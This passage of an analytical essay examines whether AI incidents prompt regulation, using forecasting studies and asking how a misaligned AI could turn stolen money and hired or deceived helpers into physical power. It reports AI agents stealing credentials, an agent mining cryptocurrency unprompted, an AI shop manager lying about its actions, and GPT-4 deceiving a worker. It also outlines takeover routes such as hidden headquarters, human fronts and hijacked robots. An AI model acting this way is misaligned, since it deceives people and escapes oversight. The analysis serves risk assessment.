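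It is hard to tell whether people have become used to AI fraud, because they were already used to fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists losses of $929 million from romance and confidence scams in 2025, slightly more than the total for AI, and such scams existed long before chatbots. An AI-written scam looks to most people like a familiar crime, and official advice treats it as one. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) mentions AI as one of the technologies that will change cybercrime, then promotes a campaign to help organizations improve their digital security. That is sensible advice about misuse, but it does not address the companies that build the models.

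Databases of AI incidents cover more kinds of harm, but their totals are even harder to interpret. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) analysed a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023, and a peak of 844 in early 2024. The paper's data end in October 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

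The monitor finds incidents through news reports. An event therefore appears in it only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and persuades a journalist to write about it:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share linked to AI × share reported

The monthly count rose about 42-fold between 2018 and the peak. If, hypothetically, journalists' greater interest in AI had raised the share of incidents that reached the news from 5% to 50% over the same period, actual incidents would have risen only about fourfold. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 did give journalists a reason to look for such stories. The number of people using AI also grew enormously, so even a real increase in incidents doesn't show that each use became more dangerous.

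Normalization would distort the count in the other direction. If journalists grew bored with AI failures, they would report fewer of them, and the monitor would show a decline that an optimist could mistake for safety, even though the harm continued. Counts can also fall because safeguards improve. Cebrian and colleagues describe a June 2023 ChatGPT update that made jailbreaks harder, after which the number of jailbreak prompts in their data fell.

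They also simulated what happens when regulators receive more reports than they can investigate. If officials always deal with the most serious reports first, they tend to favour reports from experts and neglect those from ordinary users, who may then stop sending them. This result comes partly from the model's assumption that the harms experts report typically have more potential for damage. But an agency could plausibly become used to harm in this way without anyone deciding to ignore it, because fewer everyday problems would reach the official record.

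### Whether concern faded after July

The political record from July to November 2026 shows no sign that politicians were quickly getting used to AI incidents. Members of Congress were still proposing new bills in October, and the House had a new caucus on AI safety by the end of November. If politicians had been getting used to the incidents, their activity should have declined as disclosures continued.

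However, the November 3 election gave politicians a reason to respond to any issue that voters cared about. Bills also take time to write, so a proposal announced in October may reflect alarm from July. Downs's cycle could easily last several years, so four months is too short to test it. What the new caucus does in 2027 and 2028 will be stronger evidence, because by then the Hugging Face attack will no longer be new and the drawbacks of slowing AI development will be clearer.

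In the exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. This doesn't show whether the incidents changed opinion either, because the poll was taken only once, after the incidents, and it combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills. To find out, a pollster would have to ask similar groups the same question before and after July.

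Even then, a small change would be hard to detect. Suppose two polls each interview 1,000 randomly chosen people, and about half of them say they are very worried about AI. The margin of error on the difference between the polls is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points.

A rise from 50% to 53% could therefore be chance. A ten-point rise would clearly be more than chance, but it wouldn't show that the attack caused it, because people also heard about job losses, electricity prices and new models that summer.

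A survey experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would randomly assign some people to read about one AI incident, others to read about five, and a control group to read about something else. If those who read about five were less worried than those who read about one, that would support normalization, while more worry would support the idea that alarm accumulates. The researchers would also need to ask whether people support specific rules, because a person can become more worried about AI and still oppose a limit on training. Any effect might also fade. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, most of the effect on people's political opinions disappeared within months.

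### What forecasters expected from a deadly warning

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 22 people what would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half were "concerned" specialists, and half were "skeptics", mainly superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events). They studied each other's arguments for eight weeks. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

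Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would never recover. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

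One question was about "escalating warning shots". It required two disasters caused by AI by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to come within three years of the first and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage, again within three days. Purely digital attacks could meet both conditions if they did enough financial damage.

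The table gives the median forecasts for this question and three related ones. "Risk" means the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few. They answered the question about escalating warning shots in both the ten-minute and the hour-long format.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
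|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% | 32% / 22% | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, ten-minute answer | 9% | 37% / 23% | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, one-hour answer | 5% | 17% / 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
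| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown, one-hour answer | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

The concerned group reversed its view of how escalating warning shots would affect the risk. In the quick forecast, two disasters would have raised its median estimate from 23% to 37%, but in the longer one, the same disasters would have lowered it to 17%. The group had only 11 people, so the median was one person's answer, and a few changes of mind could have caused the reversal. It could also reflect a difficulty with the question itself.

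A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises a forecast of the risk, but it may also frighten people into acting, which lowers the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants combined all the implications of a "yes".

A made-up forecaster shows how much the expected response matters. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and a 60% chance that it is easier to control, in which case the risk is 5%. Her overall estimate is 23%. She also thinks escalating disasters would happen in 12% of the hard cases and 4% of the easy ones. If they did happen, she would raise the chance that AI is hard to control from 40% to 67%:

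0.4 × 0.12 / (0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.04) ≈ 0.67

Her estimate of the risk rises to 35% if she expects nobody to respond, and falls to 17.5% if she expects a response that halves the risk. These figures are close to the group's two medians, 37% and 17%. The participants may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows that the same interpretation of a disaster can lead someone to raise or lower her estimate, depending only on whether she expects people to react.

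The longer forecast made the disasters look worse to the skeptics. They had argued that AI was unlikely to do great harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. Two disasters of increasing size would show that both claims were wrong. A second disaster ten times as deadly as the first would mean that the first had failed as a warning, so the question's premise already includes much of what we would expect from normalization.

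A yes would have raised the skeptics' estimate 13-fold, to 1.3%, but they saw only a 1-in-400 chance of a yes, so on average the question was not very informative for them. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative each question was by combining the size of the change with its probability, then expressed the result as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The longer question about escalating warning shots scored 0.22% for the median concerned participant and 0.01% for the median skeptic. It would also have left a typical pair from the two groups disagreeing slightly more.

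Evidence from tests did somewhat better at bringing the groups together. The question that helped most was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For one typical pair, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from a "no", because the concerned participants would worry less if such abilities had not appeared by 2030. Some of them would also find a "yes" partly reassuring, because it would mean the evaluators had caught the problem.

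Skeptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but willing to learn from real demonstrations, which is encouraging for optimists. A forecast of 1% need not lead to complacency, and people who disagree about the probability can still agree on a law. One skeptic called 1% a high risk, and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of most people dying than to a 25% chance.

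However, the skeptics and the concerned group both paid most attention to people who already thought like them. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while for the concerned group it was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. An incident may therefore persuade people mainly when somebody they trust explains what it means. This makes a public quarrel among experts especially damaging, because each side can wait for its own experts to be alarmed.

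Six concerned participants in the study lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. Another thought it fairly likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. But the attention of 2023 was a poor guide to how soon binding rules would follow. More than three years later, the European Union has a law but has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law.

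### The strange result on administrative disempowerment

A second FRI study asked about a kind of harm that AI systems could do without killing anyone. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their minds.

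One question concerned an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It would count as a yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country did at least one of the following:

- froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP for more than a year
- prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restricted the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
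- limited internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restricted more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

This is the sort of early harm that the optimists' argument describes, because it is digital and social, most people would survive it, and it would be very visible. The experts' forecasts implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if such an event happened as if it didn't, whereas a warning shot is supposed to reduce the danger.

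The result makes more sense if the experts saw the event mainly as evidence about the world it would happen in. A country where AI systems could shut millions of people out of an election would already have given those systems a great deal of power. The event might also weaken people's ability to respond, since they would need votes, money and communications to change the law. Losing control of an election would be much harder to recover from than a stolen password.

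These numbers deserve little weight, however. Different experts answered different questions, so McCaslin and colleagues took the group's average estimate of the probability of extinction, 17%, and multiplied it by the average proportional change for each event. Only four to six experts forecast at each point in the tree, and the research team has cautioned against relying heavily on any one figure. The team has also suggested that experts might expect a stronger reaction to deaths or property damage than to this kind of event. The concerned group's longer forecast about escalating disasters is consistent with that suggestion. Many of the same people took part in both studies, although the studies defined catastrophe somewhat differently.

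For the superforecasters, this question was the second most informative of those that McCaslin and colleagues compared with popular questions from forecasting websites. It scored 3.55% on the scale where 100% means knowing the final outcome. The top question, at 6.34%, combined large-scale deaths caused by AI with an ineffectual response. If people did become used to serious AI harm and failed to act on it, that would itself be a reason to expect worse.

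### What events have answered so far

Most of these questions stay open until the end of the decade. The incidents of 2026 fell far short of the thresholds for a deadly warning shot, and no AI system is known to have caused the deaths or damage that the escalating question requires. The FBI's total for a full year of AI-related fraud was $893 million, less than the $1 billion in damage that the first disaster in that question would have to cause within three days.

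The question about a developer disabling a power-seeking system is much closer to a yes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took passwords and gained administrator-level control of another company's machines. OpenAI later paused much of its work with its most capable models and reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A strict judge could still answer no, because pausing work or withholding a product is different from disabling a system. But even a clear yes would have raised the median skeptic's estimate only to 0.20%, still far below the concerned group's.

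It is less clear whether AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown. Models now often copy themselves successfully in tests, but AISI judged in late 2025 that they would probably fail in the real world. The July agents got some of the necessary resources by stealing credentials, but that doesn't show they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

The concerned group has so far been too hopeful about policy. Its median member gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, compared with 10% for the median skeptic. President Trump's June 2026 order allows officials to vet the most advanced models, which is weaker than a general testing requirement. About three years remain, so the 80% forecast could still prove right. But whether testing was required made no difference to either group's median estimate of the risk.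 An enforced international pause of at least six months would have mattered far more to the concerned group, lowering its median estimate to 9%, but the group saw only a 5% chance of one.

Eli Lifland's 2022 estimate, described earlier, shows why the arrival of a warning may change a forecast so little. He gave a warning shot a 75% chance, but the product of his four probabilities was only about 0.66%. If the Hugging Face attack counts as the warning shot, the first probability becomes 100% and the product rises to about 0.88%. If a good plan and the influence to get it adopted were also certain, the product would be 5%, his estimate of the chance that the plan would make the difference.

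Such a product is also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. If each of Lifland's four numbers were 30% higher, the result would be 1.9%, almost three times his estimate. And the product covers only cases in which people working on alignment supply the plan. Hawley's liability bill shows that a politician can respond to an AI incident for other reasons, so the chance of a useful response could be higher than the product even if all four numbers are right.

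## Whether money and influence gained online can buy physical capability

The pessimists' other main reply is that a misaligned system could gain money and influence during the early digital period, then use them to acquire the physical capability it lacks. If so, the length of that period depends on more than how fast engineers improve robots, and people could run out of time even if they stayed alarmed by every AI incident.

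### How a system without a body could act

Carlsmith's list of ways to gain power includes several that don't require a body. An AI system could hack into other computers, rent computing power, earn or steal money, and hide its activity. It could take over automated factories and laboratories, or get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. Carlsmith gives the list partly to show how many obstacles such a system would face. It would have to hack through the defences of its own time, which other AI systems might have strengthened. Some of what it wanted would also be hard to acquire secretly, such as a factory for advanced computer chips, which costs billions of dollars.

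In the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a remote worker can. Because training such a system costs far more than running it, he estimates that its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

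These AIs would need what Karnofsky calls a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. People they had paid, deceived or threatened could rent it for them. The authorities might not notice, because the property would officially belong to humans. The AIs could also stay on a company's servers and pretend to be doing the company's work.

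Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, because he asks only whether they could succeed. His argument also relies heavily on there being a very large number of AIs. A single escaped agent with a stolen bank account would be much weaker than hundreds of millions of skilled workers, so the argument applies better to a time when AI can do most remote jobs than to the agents of 2026.

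An AI system would have to complete four steps to turn money and influence gained online into physical capability. Different institutions can interrupt each step.

| Link | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Gaining money | Secure software, fraud detection, competition from other sellers and thieves |
| Keeping the money | Identity checks at banks and exchanges, frozen accounts, victims who recover their funds |
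| Hiring people or buying equipment | Suppliers who check their customers, licensing rules, workers who refuse or report |
| Keeping control of what it bought | Police, inspectors, dishonest accomplices, manufacturers that can disable a machine |

### Gaining money

The most precise evidence on theft comes from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly. Researchers can copy a contract as it stood on a particular day and measure how much an AI agent would have stolen, without touching real funds.

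Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts that real attackers had robbed. They looked separately at robberies that took place after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized them. On these contracts, three models found ways to take up to $4.6 million in total, although two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. The amount the best models could take had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but the team expects that trend to level off.

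Those contracts all had known flaws, so the total doesn't show what an agent would earn by searching for new ones. In October 2025, the team ran two agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. One search of the whole set with GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. Halving the cost of the search would have made the profit about nine times larger, so falling prices could soon make this kind of theft much more attractive.

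But thieves have to compete with other people who find the same flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money from one of the flawed contracts, an anonymous volunteer rescued it first and returned it to its owners. Four days after an agent found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. As more people run such agents, each flaw will probably stay exploitable for less time.

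A newer test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), produced much larger sums. It reports that GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulation from 200 contracts that attackers had already robbed, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. The researchers told the agents what type of flaw each contract had and which function contained it. Memorization of past attacks explains little of the result, since the success score of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell only from 44.9% to 38.8% on the most recent attacks. The hints may explain more, since *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which hints raised success from 62.5% to 95.8%. The same paper reports that agents failed to exploit any of 22 real incidents from start to finish, in 110 pairings of an agent with an incident.

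That complete failure is hard to reconcile with the results of Xiao and colleagues, whose agents exploited many real contracts. Differences in tools and in the choice of incidents may explain part of the gap. Agents can steal from some contracts, but the only one of these tests that measured the cost of finding new victims produced a tiny profit. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in the full *CyberChainBench* collection were designed to let their owners replace faulty code, so defenders who find a flaw first may still be unable to fix it.

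Agents have done worse at running legitimate businesses. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real companies, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to run a profitable shop in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After about four months, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that Luna was "down $62,000". But Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance had fallen to $61,200, a loss of $38,800. The $62,000 loss is so close to the $61,200 balance that one report may have confused the money left with the money lost.

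If the rent also came out of the account, four months of it would explain $30,000 of the loss, and a human manager might have struggled too. GPT-5's simulated profit of $218 wouldn't have covered one day's rent on the shop.

Andon Labs' other businesses have had mixed results. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports just over $14,000 in sales, before costs, from seven AI-run vending machines. According to Observer, an earlier machine at Anthropic's office lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into steep discounts. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes early success at an AI-run café in Stockholm, although many of the first customers may have come out of curiosity.

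In all these tests, people told the agents to make money, but at least one other agent reportedly tried to without being asked. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had used their computers to mine cryptocurrency during training, although none of its instructions called for this. They found out through their security monitoring. The case shows that an agent can start looking for money by itself, but it doesn't show that ROME had any plan for spending it.

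### Keeping the money

Most landlords and employees don't accept cryptocurrency, so an AI system that stole some would usually need a bank, an exchange or a payment company to pay rent or wages with it. These companies generally have to check who their customers are. An AI system can't pass such a check honestly, because the law doesn't treat it as a person who can own an account. Luna once offered to send an employee an advance on her wages through the payment app Venmo, Entrepreneur reports, but it had no Venmo account. The money it controlled was in an account that people had opened and could close.

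Identity checks are weaker against a system with a human partner or a convincing false identity, such as the deepfakes in the Arup fraud. A system trying only to run more copies of itself might also need to convert less of its cryptocurrency, because some companies that rent out computers accept it as payment. The smart contract tests don't show how serious these weaknesses are, because they end as soon as the agent has the cryptocurrency.

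### Hiring people and buying equipment

Agents have already hired people. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, held interviews and hired two workers for the shop's opening. One of them, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna said no, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, another agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, all without human help.

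But both workers at the shop were legally employed by a human-run company, Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay. Its founders also signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes had trouble with. People may be much more willing to take orders from an AI when a real company pays them and they can sue it.

Luna was also a poor manager. It forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and later approved every request for time off, even when this forced the shop to close. According to Entrepreneur, one employee said, "I have to boss the boss." Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written itself. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also lied about its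 actions, watched its staff and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. That entry includes an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than the interviews with employees.

An agent this forgetful would have trouble running a secret project, but better memory could fix many of these faults. Deception can also make hiring easier. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. A researcher had helped GPT-4, and the task took the worker very little effort, so the test showed only that a person might do a small favour for an AI without realising it was an AI.

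The people in these cases did harmless work. A dangerous project would need people who didn't understand what they were doing or didn't care, and every extra recruit would increase the risk of exposure. If 20 workers each had an independent 10% chance of reporting the project, the chance that none of them did would be about 12% (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). This protection depends on workers knowing enough to be suspicious, and someone whose part of the project looks like an ordinary delivery job would have no reason to report it.

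Suppliers can refuse customers they can't identify, and they can ask why a customer wants goods such as dangerous chemicals or made-to-order DNA. They have much less reason to question somebody who rents a warehouse or buys ordinary machinery.

### Keeping control of what it bought

Police can find physical property, and whoever holds the lease can go to prison. An accomplice could also keep the AI system's money, and the system couldn't sue, although it might be able to blackmail the accomplice. Karnofsky thinks an AI system with a well-established headquarters could protect it as some small countries protect themselves, by becoming dangerous enough that others hesitate to attack. This seems most plausible late in the process. Until then, the system would depend on people who could betray it and buildings it couldn't defend.

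An AI system might avoid all of these problems by taking over machines that others had already bought. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones, may one day be "a software update away" from control by an attacker, such as a hostile state or a misaligned AI. Hacking, which is one of the things AI systems do best, would then give them physical capability without money or accomplices. The danger would grow with the number of capable robots in use, even if AI systems had little money.

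This is a policy analysis and doesn't test whether an AI could carry out such an attack. Vermeer and colleagues also think that robots will do more good than harm in most settings and that existing security practices could reduce the risk. They want manufacturers to build robots for specialized jobs and governments to require minimum levels of security. They would also ban combinations of abilities that are too dangerous together. They admit that most such limits would have economic costs. But they argue that governments should prepare the institutions now, because waiting for the technology will probably leave too little time.

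### North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

The best evidence that online theft can pay for weapons is a human case, North Korea. In March 2024, a United Nations panel of experts said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. The attacks brought in about $3 billion, which reportedly helped fund the country's nuclear and missile programmes. One government told the panel that illicit cyber activity funded 40% of the country's weapons of mass destruction programmes. American officials have made similar claims about the missile programme. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea within a week.

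If these bodies are right, North Korea has managed all four links repeatedly, despite sanctions meant to break the second and third. Investigators could trace much of the Bybit money because blockchains are public, but two months after the theft, the company's chief executive said they had frozen only about 4% of it and lost track of about 28%.

North Korea has also paid foreigners to be physically present where its own workers could not be, and a misaligned AI system would need similar helpers. In July 2025, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for keeping company laptops in her home so that North Korean computer specialists could pose as remote workers in the United States. They got jobs at more than 300 American companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million. It ran for about three years before the FBI searched her home,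 so law enforcement worked, but slowly.

North Korea's use of stolen cryptocurrency to fund weapons is poor evidence that a thief can build an arms industry from nothing, though it is good evidence that a thief can keep and spend the money. The state already controlled the weapons factories, engineers and land, and it tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, before Bitcoin existed. The stolen cryptocurrency helped to pay for something it was already building, and its army prevented anyone from seizing the result. An AI system starting with only a stolen fortune would have none of these advantages.

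A misaligned system could gain physical capability by working with a state. A government might provide factories and protection in exchange for money or help with hacking. Karnofsky mentions such a bargain as one way for AIs to defend their territory. No such arrangement is known, and a government would have good reason to distrust the AI, but its leaders might think they were the ones using it.

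### Influence over institutions

Persuading people is different from having authority over an institution. An AI that changes someone's opinion can't then give that person orders, and the opinion may soon change back. Authority lasts because a law, a contract or a chain of command requires other people to obey whoever holds the position. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might try to get this kind of power by lobbying, by capturing regulators or by helping particular politicians or companies. No AI system is known to have gained institutional authority that people could not take back.

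People have given AI systems limited authority. Luna could hire and dismiss workers, but Andon Labs monitored its messages and could replace it. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement, but the decree made Rama responsible for it, so a human kept the legal power. Even widely used systems had no power to prevent their own removal. When export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its best models in June 2026, customers lost access immediately.

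In Karnofsky's main scenario, hostile AIs mostly behave well, and companies and armies give them more responsibility because their work is valuable. Withdrawing that authority could become harder as organizations forget how to do the work themselves. The scenario is speculative, but if it happened, people would have no visible harm to learn from.

Developers can also spend the money their systems earn on lobbying against regulation. This could delay binding rules even if every system were perfectly aligned, but the companies' owners and managers would hold the influence. A misaligned system would benefit only if the delay left it freer to act.

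### How digital gains would shorten the interval

The optimists treat each early harm as another chance for people to respond. If the harm also brings a misaligned system closer to physical capability, it uses up some of the time available for a response. To see the effect, take the earlier timing calculation, with a five-year interval, a two-year wait for a law and a 5% chance of success per incident, and suppose that each incident also shortens the interval by one month. With r incidents a year, the interval T is

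T = 5 − rT/12, so T = 5 / (1 + r/12).

| Incidents per year | Chance of restraint if the interval stays at five years | Length of the shortened interval | Chance of restraint with the shortened interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 3.75 years | 30% |
| 8 | 71% | 3 years | 34% |
| 12 | 84% | 2.5 years | 26% |

More frequent incidents greatly improve the chance of passing a law before AI becomes physically dangerous if the time available is fixed. If each incident shortens that time, more frequent incidents hardly help, and beyond a certain point they reduce the chance. Incidents that happen too late to produce a law in time still do damage, because they also bring the physical danger closer.

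The figure of one month by which each incident shortens the interval is only an illustration, and it is far too high for anything that happened in 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took passwords and files but bought nothing. Most AI fraud enriches human criminals, who spend the money on themselves. If each incident shortened the interval by a day, the chance with four incidents a year would fall only from 46% to 45%. The pessimists' reply therefore depends on future systems that keep what they take and spend it on physical capability.

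### Whether anyone would notice

Optimists can answer that large thefts and purchases are visible. A system that stole a billion dollars and ordered a thousand robots would give people another warning, perhaps a much more frightening one than a break-in at a software company. The Bybit case supports the point about thefts, since the company announced its loss the same day. Carlsmith also expects large-scale manufacturing to be hard to hide, so a system that needed its own chip factory would probably fail for that reason alone.

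However, noticing a theft doesn't show who did it. The attacker who took $1,000 from the flawed contract could have been a person, a person using an AI agent, or an agent acting alone, and the public record of the transaction would look much the same. People already expect North Korea and ordinary criminals to steal cryptocurrency, so they might blame a misaligned system's thefts on one of those groups.

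North Korea's record also shows that people can know who is stealing, and why, without being able to stop the thefts. The UN panel published its findings for years while the thefts continued. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel shut down the following month. Eleven countries later set up a replacement outside the UN. A misaligned AI system with no territory would be easier to act against, but it might also find a government willing to protect it.

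Smaller sums are much easier to hide. A system that took $100 million in a year through many separate frauds would add only about 0.5% to the online crime losses the FBI recorded for 2025. Honest earnings might attract even less attention, because there would be no victims to report a crime. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough to prevent it. He compares it to a revolution, in which people may avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win together.

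Purchases raise the same problem. An army of robots would be conspicuous, but a rented building and a few employees would not, and some dangerous laboratory work needs little more than that. The optimists' reply is therefore strongest against plans that require heavy industry. For smaller projects, people would have to rely on banks, landlords and suppliers to check who the customer really is, and those checks would have to be in place before the first purchase.
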